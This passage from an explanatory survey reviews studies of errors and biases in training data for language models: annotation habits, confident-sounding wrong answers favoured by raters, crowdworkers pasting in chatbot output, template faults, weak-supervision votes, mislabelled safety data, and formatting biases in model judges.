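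They also tested how the pattern affected models trained on seven of the benchmarks. For all but DROP, they used two sizes of the language model T5. When trained only on items that fit the pattern, the smaller T5 (220 million parameters) averaged an F1 score of 52.6 out of 100 across those six benchmarks on new items that fit and 44 on those that didn't. Training on the full set narrowed the gap, with scores of 53.2 and 48. The larger T5 (770 million parameters) had smaller gaps in both cases, scoring 54.5 and 50 when trained only on items that fit, and 54.8 and 53.4 when trained on the full set.

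DROP, a set of questions that need arithmetic, had the widest gap. A specialised model trained only on the pattern scored 75.7 on matching questions and 31.8 on the rest. When the training set included both kinds, the same model scored 78.9 on the rest, so its earlier low score came from not having seen similar questions rather than from their difficulty. Current models are far larger than T5 and have seen far more text in pretraining, so they probably depend less on the wording of a few examples, but a house style could still spread in this way. If a guideline sheet shows three sample answers about medicines and all three open with a warning, many writers will open with one too. Because they share the habit, a check of inter-annotator agreement won't detect it.

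Guideline sheets introduce systematic bias through their example items and inconsistency through their gaps and revisions. If a developer tells annotators in March to refer questions about drug doses to a pharmacist and in May to answer them, the dataset will contain both kinds of response unless someone rewrites the March demonstrations. If the sheet doesn't mention doses, each annotator will make up their own rule.

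Such gaps seem hard to avoid in current practice, partly because clients keep their plans secret. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, a former content marketer, on a project at Mercor, which sells training data. Several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. This is demonstration writing, and each task took hours. Managers called the customer "the client" and didn't tell Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. An annotator in that position has no way to guess the intended response when the guidelines don't cover a case.

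Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and then cancelled it. In Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes being hired for and dropped from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as it can when projects change. Neither account is about label quality as such, but people who change projects every couple of weeks must keep learning new conventions, and they will learn them from the example items.

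### A confident tone hides factual errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied whether people judge a response by its facts or by how it sounds. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. A hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative, told it to sound cautious and unsure, or did not specify a tone. Crowdworkers on Prolific then marked whether each response contained various kinds of error. The researchers also marked a subset of 300 examples themselves for each kind of error, to estimate the true rate.

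| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors and ranked the three tones in the wrong order, judging the authoritative responses the most accurate when they were the least. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% of responses to 24%.

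The comparison is weakened because the "experts" were the people testing the hypothesis, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, the bias would have to be very large to produce the gap for authoritative responses, which is more than tenfold.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result very well either. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues included responses that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these decoys below the genuine response more than 97% of the time, so they were reading the responses. But they also marked the decoys as less factual, even though an off-topic response can be true and the guidelines required them to judge facts separately. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and let it influence every later judgement.

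A separate group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standard they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Scores also correlated with how assertive a response sounded (0.68). The correlation alone can't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more assertive.

One annotator might answer the paracetamol question with "Ten tablets, spaced evenly through the day," and another with "I believe it's eight, but do check the leaflet." The second answer is right, but a reviewer who shares the crowdworkers' habits is more likely to distrust it. If that happens across thousands of demonstrations, the model will learn to give wrong answers and to sound certain.

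### Planted errors that few raters penalised

In *Style Over Substance*, another study of rating, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so there was no doubt about which were real. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions that needed no special knowledge, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some versions were correct, some had one small factual error, several small ones or several serious ones, and some had an English learner's spelling or grammar. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The serious errors were obvious. For example, an answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

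Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compare two versions of a response side by side and pick the better one or call a tie. Each worker had completed over 5,000 earlier assignments, with at least 99% accepted. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts, each with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, did the same for 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

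Wu and Aji converted the choices to Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. If one version's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected score against the other is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. For crowdworkers, the long correct answer rated 1091 and the long answer with serious errors 1025. The difference of 66 points gives an expected score of 59%, not far from a coin toss. The other expected scores in this table come from the published ratings in the same way.

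| First answer against second answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct, against long with serious errors | 59% | 83% |
| Long and correct, against short and correct | 67% | 68% |
| Short and correct, against long with serious errors | 42% | 69% |

The crowdworkers preferred the long wrong answer to a correct one that was 50 words shorter, while the experts preferred the correct one. But the experts barely penalized small errors. They rated an answer with one invented name or wrong number at 1137 and the correct answer at 1162, which gives the answer with the error an expected score of 46% against the correct one.

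Wu and Aji then asked people to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, hoping that a direct question about accuracy would help. It made little difference for the crowdworkers, who rated the short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and the short answers with serious errors at 955, which is practically a tie. Wu and Aji headed that part of their paper with a plea to stop using crowdsourced annotators.

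That goes further than the evidence. The experts saw only 200 comparisons, and they differed from the crowdworkers in education, recruitment and possibly pay, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. The study also tested only how people choose between answers. Someone who misses a false figure in another person's paragraph may still write an accurate one, particularly on a subject they know. The weakness of the review stage does carry over to demonstrations. These two studies suggest that a second reader who would catch "80 tablets" will often accept "ten tablets" if the rest of the answer is fluent and detailed.

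### Time limits and slow checks

Checking a fact takes longer than noticing a tone, so annotators who are short of time neglect facts first. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 for each pair of responses they checked for errors. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than 2 minutes 50 seconds on a pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both responses, and check each response for seven kinds of error. The guidelines also asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Very few people could do all of that in the time. Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per comparison.

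In July 2023, contractors who rated answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, described their working conditions to Bloomberg. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that some earned as little as $14 an hour and had only minutes for each answer. Under their guidelines, they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check". One rater, Stackhouse, complained that an automated system flagged people who took too long. According to Fortune (2023), Google disputed this and said that Appen, the contracting company, was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond.

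A later dispute concerned GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, whose staff evaluate responses from Gemini, Bard's successor. Its reviewers were once instructed to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, but Android Authority covered a report that this had changed. Google defended the practice by saying that it wants feedback on many factors besides accuracy. That is a fair answer if the company uses ratings from reviewers without the relevant expertise only for things like format and style. However, a single overall score doesn't show which factors it reflects, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters have trouble judging such factors separately.

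In The Nation (2025), Wait, who has worked with GlobalLogic's raters, estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which gathers testimony from US data workers, also includes complaints about time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics. The union wants to organise those workers, so it has a reason to look for complaints, but the complaints match what the raters told reporters.

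Time limits cause more errors on questions that take longer to check. An annotator can confirm in ten seconds that an adult may take eight paracetamol tablets a day, but finding out what applies to someone who weighs 45 kg and takes another medicine could take ten minutes. An annotator with three minutes will get the first question right and guess at the second. This is instance-dependent noise, and hiring more annotators with the same three minutes wouldn't fix it.

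The evidence on deadlines comes from rating work, and demonstration writers may have more time. Katya's tasks took hours, at an advertised rate of $45 an hour or more, and other workers reviewed the results. At the top of the market, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes specialists who write scoring guides for Mercor and call the pay excellent. The workforce has also changed since the Bard ratings. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that it now includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent advanced-degree graduates. Better-qualified writers with more time should make fewer factual errors, but none of these reports measures whether they do.

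### Pay per task and borrowed answers

Workers paid a fixed amount per task earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the fastest way to finish a writing task has often been to use a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how many crowdworkers did so. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, which they expected to take four minutes, for a rate of $15 an hour. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's summary and finished in one minute would earn the equivalent of $60 an hour.

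The researchers trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study, before such tools were common. It was right 99% of the time on test data. They then ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It labelled 21 (46%) as synthetic at a cut-off of 50% probability, and 15 (33%) at a cut-off of 98%. These two results are the source of the widely quoted range of 33–46%, but because there were so few summaries, their 95% confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

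The keystroke record supports the classifier's labels. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but that text could have come from a chatbot or just from the abstract. The classifier labeled all five summaries typed without pasting as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it labeled ten as synthetic.

About a month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) published a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that 33% to 35% used a language model, depending on the method of counting. They then tested ways to prevent this by randomly assigning 720 workers to nine conditions, which combined three kinds of instruction with three levels of obstacle. The instructions contained no request, a hint that the summary should be in the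 worker's own words, or a direct request not to use a language model. Workers either faced no obstacle, saw the abstract as an image, or had copy and paste disabled.

The estimated rate of chatbot use was 27.6% with no request and no obstacle. A direct request combined with either obstacle lowered it to about 16%. The hint alone made no measurable difference. Asking workers afterwards wasn't reliable, since only 11 of the 31 with the most obvious signs of chatbot use (such as an impossibly fast finish) admitted to it.

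Prevention also had a drawback, because summaries that the classifier labeled synthetic kept 40.1% of the abstract's essential keywords, against 31.2% for those it labeled human. Among the summaries labeled human, those from workers who had been directly asked not to use language models kept fewer keywords than the others. A developer who wants demonstrations that cover the important points might therefore prefer the synthetic summaries.

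The drawback is that synthetic summaries resemble one another more than human ones do. On the similarity measure that Veselovsky and colleagues used in the follow-up, synthetic summaries scored 45.6% and human ones 27.1%. If forty workers paste in answers from the same model, their majority vote is no more reliable than one worker's answer, because their errors are systematic rather than independent. The developer also pays for human responses but unknowingly trains on another model's.

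All of these figures are a historical baseline from the summer of 2023, for a task that the researchers picked because it is tedious for people and easy for models. The follow-up already warned that new tools could read images and work without any copying, which would defeat both obstacles. More recently, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that multiple contractors who were helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do it. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts. These dismissals don't show how common the practice is, because they include only the people who were caught, but it has evidently continued beyond the cheap crowdwork platforms.

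Pay per piece also attracts people who have no intention of doing the work. The best-known case is Bulba Experts, a project in which Scale AI, a large seller of training data, supplied Google with material for Bard. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about it. According to Futurism, a technology news site that summarised Inc.'s report, experts in various fields were supposed to staff the project, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Many of the spammers still got paid. A former contributor told Inc. that the project had no authentication at first.

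Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had safeguards that caught spam and removed it before customers received any data (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). The two accounts are compatible, because Scale could have received a lot of spam and removed most of it before delivery. However, the three items in the definition aren't equally easy to remove. Gibberish is obvious, but Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers failed to notice incorrect information in good prose.

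Filters also remove honest writers by mistake. Scale kept files that labelled individual workers as "cheating" or "low quality", and some as "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The article draws on documents that Business Insider found open to anyone with the link. The writers banned by mistake may be unusual ones, since filters flag unusual work.

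It may not be clear who wrote a response. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in annotator accounts, in which the owner of a US or European account hires someone elsewhere to do the tasks and splits the wage. This undermines entry tests, because the person who passed the vetting isn't the person doing the work. It also undermines any method that judges labels by the account's record, because several people with different habits may share one account.

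### Tracing a fault into a model

Geva et al. and Parmar et al. trained models on the data they examined, so they could see the writers' habits cause weaknesses in the models. Their models were small and mostly picked a label or produced a short answer. Wu and Aji trained no models, and neither study of chatbot use measured what a model learns from summaries taken from chatbots.

Reporters are even further from the trained model. Their sources can describe the tasks, deadlines and guidelines, but not what the customer did with the data afterwards. Nondisclosure agreements keep many contractors quiet, and someone who has just lost a project has less reason to stay quiet than someone who is happily working. The Christian Science Monitor sets former GlobalLogic workers' accounts of Gemini beside the system's advice to glue cheese to pizza and eat a rock a day, but a joke on a web page could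 produce the same advice without an annotator's involvement.

Hosking and colleagues come closest to tracing a bias in human ratings into a chatbot. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, with Command 52B, which Cohere trained using preference scores in a different way. For responses of the same perceived quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive, as one would expect if raters reward confidence and the training amplifies it. But the two models also differ in size, pretraining data and maker, any of which could affect tone. The researchers call the finding preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent base models.

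## Audits of instruction datasets built by templates, rules and models

Much of the data in public instruction datasets comes from templates, filters and other models. A faulty program can spoil every example it produces, rather than the few a tired annotator might. Audits have found wrong answers, missing inputs and empty responses in this data, often affecting a whole task. Few audits measure how common these errors are, because most auditors looked where they expected to find some.

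### Templates

Public Pool of Prompts (P3) and Super-NaturalInstructions (SNI) are two large instruction datasets that researchers and volunteers built from older ones. Suppose an older dataset contains pairs of questions, labeled 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. A contributor writes a template that inserts each pair into a sentence asking whether the questions convey the same meaning, and changes 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a dataset combined with a template a task.

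If a contributor swaps "Yes" and "No", every response in the task is wrong, and if a template points to an empty field, every response is an empty string. Faults caused by length limits are less visible. For example, the preparation of P3 truncated long instructions, which sometimes removed the passage a question was about. The response in such a demonstration is still correct, but nothing in the instruction supports it, so the model learns to answer without evidence.

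Even a sound template passes on errors in the older dataset. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked parts of two datasets that pair English sentences with their translations into formal logic, and found annotation errors in about 42% of the items in each. Leading models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected labels. These were test items rather than training data, and many older datasets are probably cleaner, but a contributor who put such records into a template would have no warning of the errors.

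### Rules and filters

A rule can assign a response or determine whether it stays in the dataset. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) filtered its model-written instructions almost entirely by rule and kept 52,445. It dropped instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because a text-only model usually can't handle such tasks. It also dropped instructions that were too long, too short or too similar to existing ones, outputs that repeated the input, and examples with the same input but different outputs.

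Each of these rules is reasonable, but none checks whether a response is true. They also systematically remove good examples. The filter on the word "graph" removes questions about graph theory, and the rule against differing outputs removes pairs of good answers to the same question as well as real contradictions.

The responses a filter removes can bias a dataset as much as the ones it lets through. Suppose a developer wants to keep dangerous medical advice out of a dataset and drops every response that contains "overdose". The filter removes the careful paracetamol answers, which warn that more than eight tablets a day is an overdose, and keeps the ones that give the dose with no warning. Every remaining response may be accurate, so an auditor reading them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

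### Labelling functions that vote

When no single rule is reliable enough, a developer can write several and combine their votes, which is known as weak supervision. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents a system for this, in which users write labelling functions, short programs that each apply one heuristic. To sort forum answers about medicines into safe and unsafe, one function might compare the dose with the leaflet, another look for alarming words, and a third check the author's reputation on the forum. The developer can then use the resulting category to choose which answers become demonstrations, or turn it into a response with a template.

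Snorkel has no correct labels to check the functions against, so it has to infer how reliable each one is from how often they agree. A simplified version shows the principle. Let function $i$ be right with probability $a_i$, whatever the true label, and let the functions' errors be independent. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $c_{ij}$ is twice their agreement rate minus one, then

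$$c_{ij} = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad (2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Suppose functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of $c$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for functions 1, 2 and 3 without using any checked labels.

The method goes wrong when functions share a mistake. Suppose functions 2 and 3 both look for the same alarming words, so they always agree, and each is right 80% of the time. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of function 1, which is actually right 90% of the time, at 74%. Ratner and colleagues designed Snorkel for functions whose accuracies and correlations are unknown. But it can't detect a wrong assumption that all the functions share, because its only evidence of error is disagreement between them.

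The approach can still be worthwhile. In a user study, subject experts using Snorkel built models 2.8 times faster, and those models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. On the datasets that Ratner and colleagues tested, models trained with Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

### Models that write the responses

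In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, wrote its own training data. Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then identified which new instructions were classification tasks and wrote inputs and outputs for all of them. Because its own instructions served as examples for later ones, a quirk in an early instruction could spread.

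When GPT-3 wrote the input before the label, the inputs tended to belong to one class. For a task on spotting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks, so GPT-3 first listed the possible labels and then wrote an input for each.

One of the researchers then checked 200 of the instructions, with one example for each.

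| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all of these valid? | 54% |

The sample was random, so the result applies to the whole dataset, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way on the last figure. The result depends on the judgement of a single reviewer, who was also a co-author.

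Training GPT-3 on this data nevertheless raised its ROUGE-L score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written data. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order. Before training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should. A wrong answer of the right kind and length can teach a model when to stop almost as well as a correct one, so the gain is weak evidence about how much harm the wrong answers did.

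Wang and colleagues also had a newer version of InstructGPT rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the new outputs did 10% better in human ratings. The rewriting changed the style of the responses as well as their accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing errors.

### DONKII

In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for errors in P3, SNI and Alpaca, using a different method to establish the errors in each dataset. Alpaca is a set of 52,000 examples that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated following the *Self-Instruct* recipe.

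The researchers ranked the tasks in P3 by how badly a model predicted the responses and read examples from the 20 worst. They found empty outputs, incorrect outputs and instructions that had lost their context. They corrected these tasks and then inserted similar errors into 20 tasks so that they would know which examples were faulty. All 12,237 faulty examples in their version of P3 are therefore artificial.

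For SNI, they compared each task as originally uploaded with the version after peer review. Of 1,613 tasks, 455 had at least one changed output. Three annotators compared the two versions without knowing which was which, and for 17 tasks all three agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error. For Alpaca, they drew 300 examples that volunteers had changed or removed in a cleaned-up copy, and paired each with a similar example from that copy. They counted an error only if all three annotators agreed after discussion, which gave 146 faulty examples.

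The errors fell into six categories:

| Category | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | One sentence reports a rise in the S&P 500 and another a rise in the Nasdaq; the response calls them paraphrases | Flipped label |
| Facts and mathematics | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 is given as 6.4 | The response adds the numbers correctly to 34, but 34/5 is 6.8 |
| Noise | The input field for an essay task contains "No input required." | Leftover from the generation process |
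| Underspecified input | A request to turn an article into a tweet, without the article; the response announces the rescue of 63 bears | Invented content |
| Wrong modality | A request to summarise a New York Times article, with only its web address; the response summarises it | The model could not open the page |
| Formatting | A response contains "togotothe tidepool" | Missing spaces |

The invented summaries are especially harmful because they read well. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for missing input instead of making it up. A model trained on the bear tweet learns to make it up, and may do so whenever a user forgets to attach a document.

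None of these counts is an error rate. The 17 tasks are about 1% of SNI, but the annotators checked only tasks whose outputs reviewers had changed, so they would have missed any error the reviewers missed. Their own instructions were also to be lenient and to treat doubtful cases as equal. However, the SNI errors they did confirm are no longer in the current version. The Alpaca examples came from those that volunteers had already found faulty, so 146 out of 52,000 is not the dataset's error rate.

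Volunteers found 146 errors in Alpaca, of which 77 were noise and only 14 were errors of fact or mathematics. The real share of factual errors could be much higher, because the volunteers found errors partly by rule, and a rule finds text such as "No input required." far more easily than a wrong number.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that errors in the template-based datasets cluster by task, often affecting a large proportion of a task's examples. SNI's 64 formatting errors, for instance, match the number of examples the team would take from a single task. Someone who reads one example from each task is therefore more likely to notice such an error than someone who reads a random sample of the same size, since large tasks take up most of a random sample.

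### Two results on trained models

The team also ran a preliminary test of whether these errors matter. They trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on 6,985 examples from the 17 faulty SNI tasks and 100 other tasks, with an error rate of about 8%. They trained another copy on the same tasks with the errors corrected. On new tasks, the model trained on corrected data scored 35.9 on ROUGE-L and the other scored 35.7. The model trained on the errors also correctly answered some questions that had wrong answers in its training data.

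One P3 template, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, had an empty string as the response in every example. Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave this template to T0, a published model trained on P3, and it always responded with an empty string.

The two results are compatible. T0's training data contained no correct responses to that template, and the template's wording always predicted the fault, so no training example counteracted it. The T5 experiment tested only tasks that were not in the training data, so errors could lower the score only if they spread to other tasks. A fault that appears only when a user asks for the same task would barely affect that score. The experiment also compared only one pair of models, and a gap of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. A developer who relied on the average score would have concluded that the errors were harmless and missed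 a failure like T0's.

### Labels in safety datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, audited labels that mark text as harmful or harmless. These labels affect instruction tuning when developers use them to choose which conversations a model should imitate. In one of the datasets, a user asks for insults for French people and the assistant lists several slurs, yet the label is "safe". In another, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the assistant replies that this can't be done legally, yet the label is "unsafe". A developer who trained on only the conversations marked safe would include the slurs and leave out the refusal.

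Zhu and colleagues report an average label error rate of 6.16% across 11 datasets. Seven of these are different labels on the same two million online comments, so the 11 datasets come from only five sources. An algorithm found the errors, and people did not fully verify them. The algorithm represents each text as a list of numbers, finds the texts with the most similar numbers, and flags a label that differs from those of its neighbours. This relies on the assumption that similar texts deserve the same label, which is doubtful for conversations, because an answer and a refusal to the same question share most of their words. The algorithm also can't find an error that all the neighbours share.

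The two highest figures, 15.11% and 12.36%, come from datasets by Anthropic, and Zhu and colleagues introduced some of the label errors themselves when they converted the data for their audit. In one dataset, people had compared pairs of conversations and marked the more harmless one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair, labelling the preferred conversation harmless and the other harmful. If both were harmful, or both harmless, this rule mislabels exactly one of them, even if the original comparison was right. They estimate that about half of the labels were wrong after the split, which is no better than chance. The other dataset has one score per conversation, which they applied to every exchange in it. A harmless opening such as "I just need help coming up with a plan" can then count as harmful because of what came later.

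The average for the other nine sets of labels is about 4.5%. The splitting error also affects demonstrations. A developer who uses the preferred response from each comparison as a demonstration assumes that response was good, but both may have been bad.

Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the corrected labels. On BeaverTails, a set of conversations from Peking University, BERT's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.1%. But they had also run the algorithm on the test labels, so some of the gain came from testing the classifier against labels the algorithm had changed. On test conversations where the old and new labels agreed, the gain was only 0.4 points.

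### Audits of newer datasets

More recent datasets appear much better than Alpaca, although the grader is often a model. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to grade two of the main open datasets, Tulu 3 (0.94 million examples) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million). The model rated over 80% of the instructions good or excellent and about 10% poor or very poor, usually because they were unclear or lacked context. In single-turn examples, responses to poor instructions also tended to score lower. The response scores measure how helpful and relevant a response appears, so they don't show how many responses are factually wrong.

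Filtering by grade can also distort a dataset. Djuhera and colleagues kept only the examples with the best grades from Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. The grader had not marked any category as unwanted, but some categories shrank. Questions seeking information made up 25% of Tulu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk, but only 12% of the filtered set. A Llama model trained on the filtered set solved 48.8% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 50.6% and 52.4% for models trained on samples of the original datasets. Relaxing the threshold for the categories that had shrunk raised the score to 51.2%.

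Datasets also have different flaws. *LongForge* (2026) used an automated method to score seven datasets of instructions about long documents for seven kinds of failure, including ungrounded, unsupported and incomplete answers. Six of the seven kinds were the worst problem in at least one dataset, and no dataset did badly on all seven. Two experienced auditors checked 346 examples and largely agreed with the automated results. A cleaning rule that works on one dataset may therefore do little for another.

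Models wrote all the tasks in *QUEST* (2026), a dataset for training research agents. Annotators checked 200 random examples and approved 99% of the questions that had a definite answer and 98% of the open-ended tasks, compared with 54% of examples for *Self-Instruct*. The QUEST and Self-Instruct results aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and the QUEST team audited its own work, but the improvement is too large to be an artefact. With one fault in a sample of 100, the true fault rate could still be around 5%.

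*QUEST* kept only the responses that an automatic grader marked correct. The audit found two grading errors, both wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Any such filter should be expected to leave errors of this kind, because good responses that it wrongly rejects are dropped from the dataset, while bad ones that it wrongly accepts are used for training. The remaining errors are therefore ones the grader failed to detect, and running it again would probably not find them.

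### Models compared with crowdworkers

Developers also use models to label existing text. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same written instructions for sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and about thirty times cheaper, at less than a third of a cent per label.

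Accuracy here means agreement with trained political science students, counting only the texts on which two of them had agreed. Consistency is a separate matter:

| Annotators | Share of texts given the same label twice |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 56% |
| Trained students | 79% |
| ChatGPT, temperature 1 | 91% |
| ChatGPT, temperature 0.2 | 97% |

ChatGPT was clearly more consistent than people, but it could be consistently wrong. It was right only 59% of the time when deciding whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation, a yes-or-no question, because it kept misjudging tweets about the suspension of particular users. If its runs agreed on this task about as often as on the others, most of those errors would have recurred each time, so asking it again would have changed very little.

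He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, objected that such comparisons set a model against individual workers, while a competent team would collect many labels, remove poor workers and aggregate the rest. They tested this approach with 415 Mechanical Turk workers, who sorted 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five categories such as "method" and "finding". Each segment received 20 labels in each of two interfaces. The best crowd accuracy was 81.5%, against 83.6% for GPT-4, so most of the model's advantage had disappeared. The objection seems right, although the task differed from those of Gilardi and colleagues.

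The crowd's result also shows that people, like models, can make systematic errors. If each worker had been right 60% of the time and had spread wrong labels evenly over the other four categories, the right label would have averaged 12 of the 20 votes and each wrong label two. The crowd would then have been right almost every time. But it was wrong on 18.5% of the pieces, so many workers must have made the same mistakes.

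The crowd was better than GPT-4 at recognising findings but worse at everything else. Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's labels from the better interface raised accuracy to 87.5% with the best of eight aggregation methods, but only two of the eight beat GPT-4 alone.

### Biases that several models share

Combining several models helps less if they have the same preferences. Developers have models grade demonstrations before training, and a grader that favours a certain look will select more demonstrations that have it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on a related task, judging other models' responses. Soumik wrote pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text). The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose.

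| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This gap suggests that readability alone doesn't explain the judges' preference. Newer models may behave differently. Soumik found, for example, that the older tendency to favour the first response had nearly vanished.

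The judges disagree about length, so a mixed panel would partly cancel that bias, but it would make the formatting bias worse. If the first three judges in the table never called a tie, they would choose markdown in 88%, 86% and 84% of pairs. If they also judged independently, the majority vote would go to markdown in about 95% of pairs. Aggregation strengthens whatever most of the annotators prefer, even if that preference has nothing to do with quality.

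A model trained on another model's labels tends to inherit its mistakes. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, had large models mark names in four text datasets and trained smaller models on the results. The scores below are F1, out of 100:

| Dataset | Small model, clean labels | Small model, large model's labels | Large model itself |
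|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The small models scored much higher with clean labels than with the large models' labels, which left them within about three points of their teacher. In the GPT-2 experiment of Abreu and colleagues, by contrast, a model far outperformed its 100 sources because each source made different mistakes. Here one source produced all the labels, so there were no correct labels from other sources to outweigh its errors.

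The same large model also made different errors with different prompts. On NoiseBench, 50% of its errors with one prompt were names labeled as the wrong type, while with a plainer prompt the most common error was labeling text that wasn't a name (43%). The bias in model-made labels therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model, and editing the prompt halfway through a project creates a dataset with two different biases.

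### Fewer errors, but the same ones

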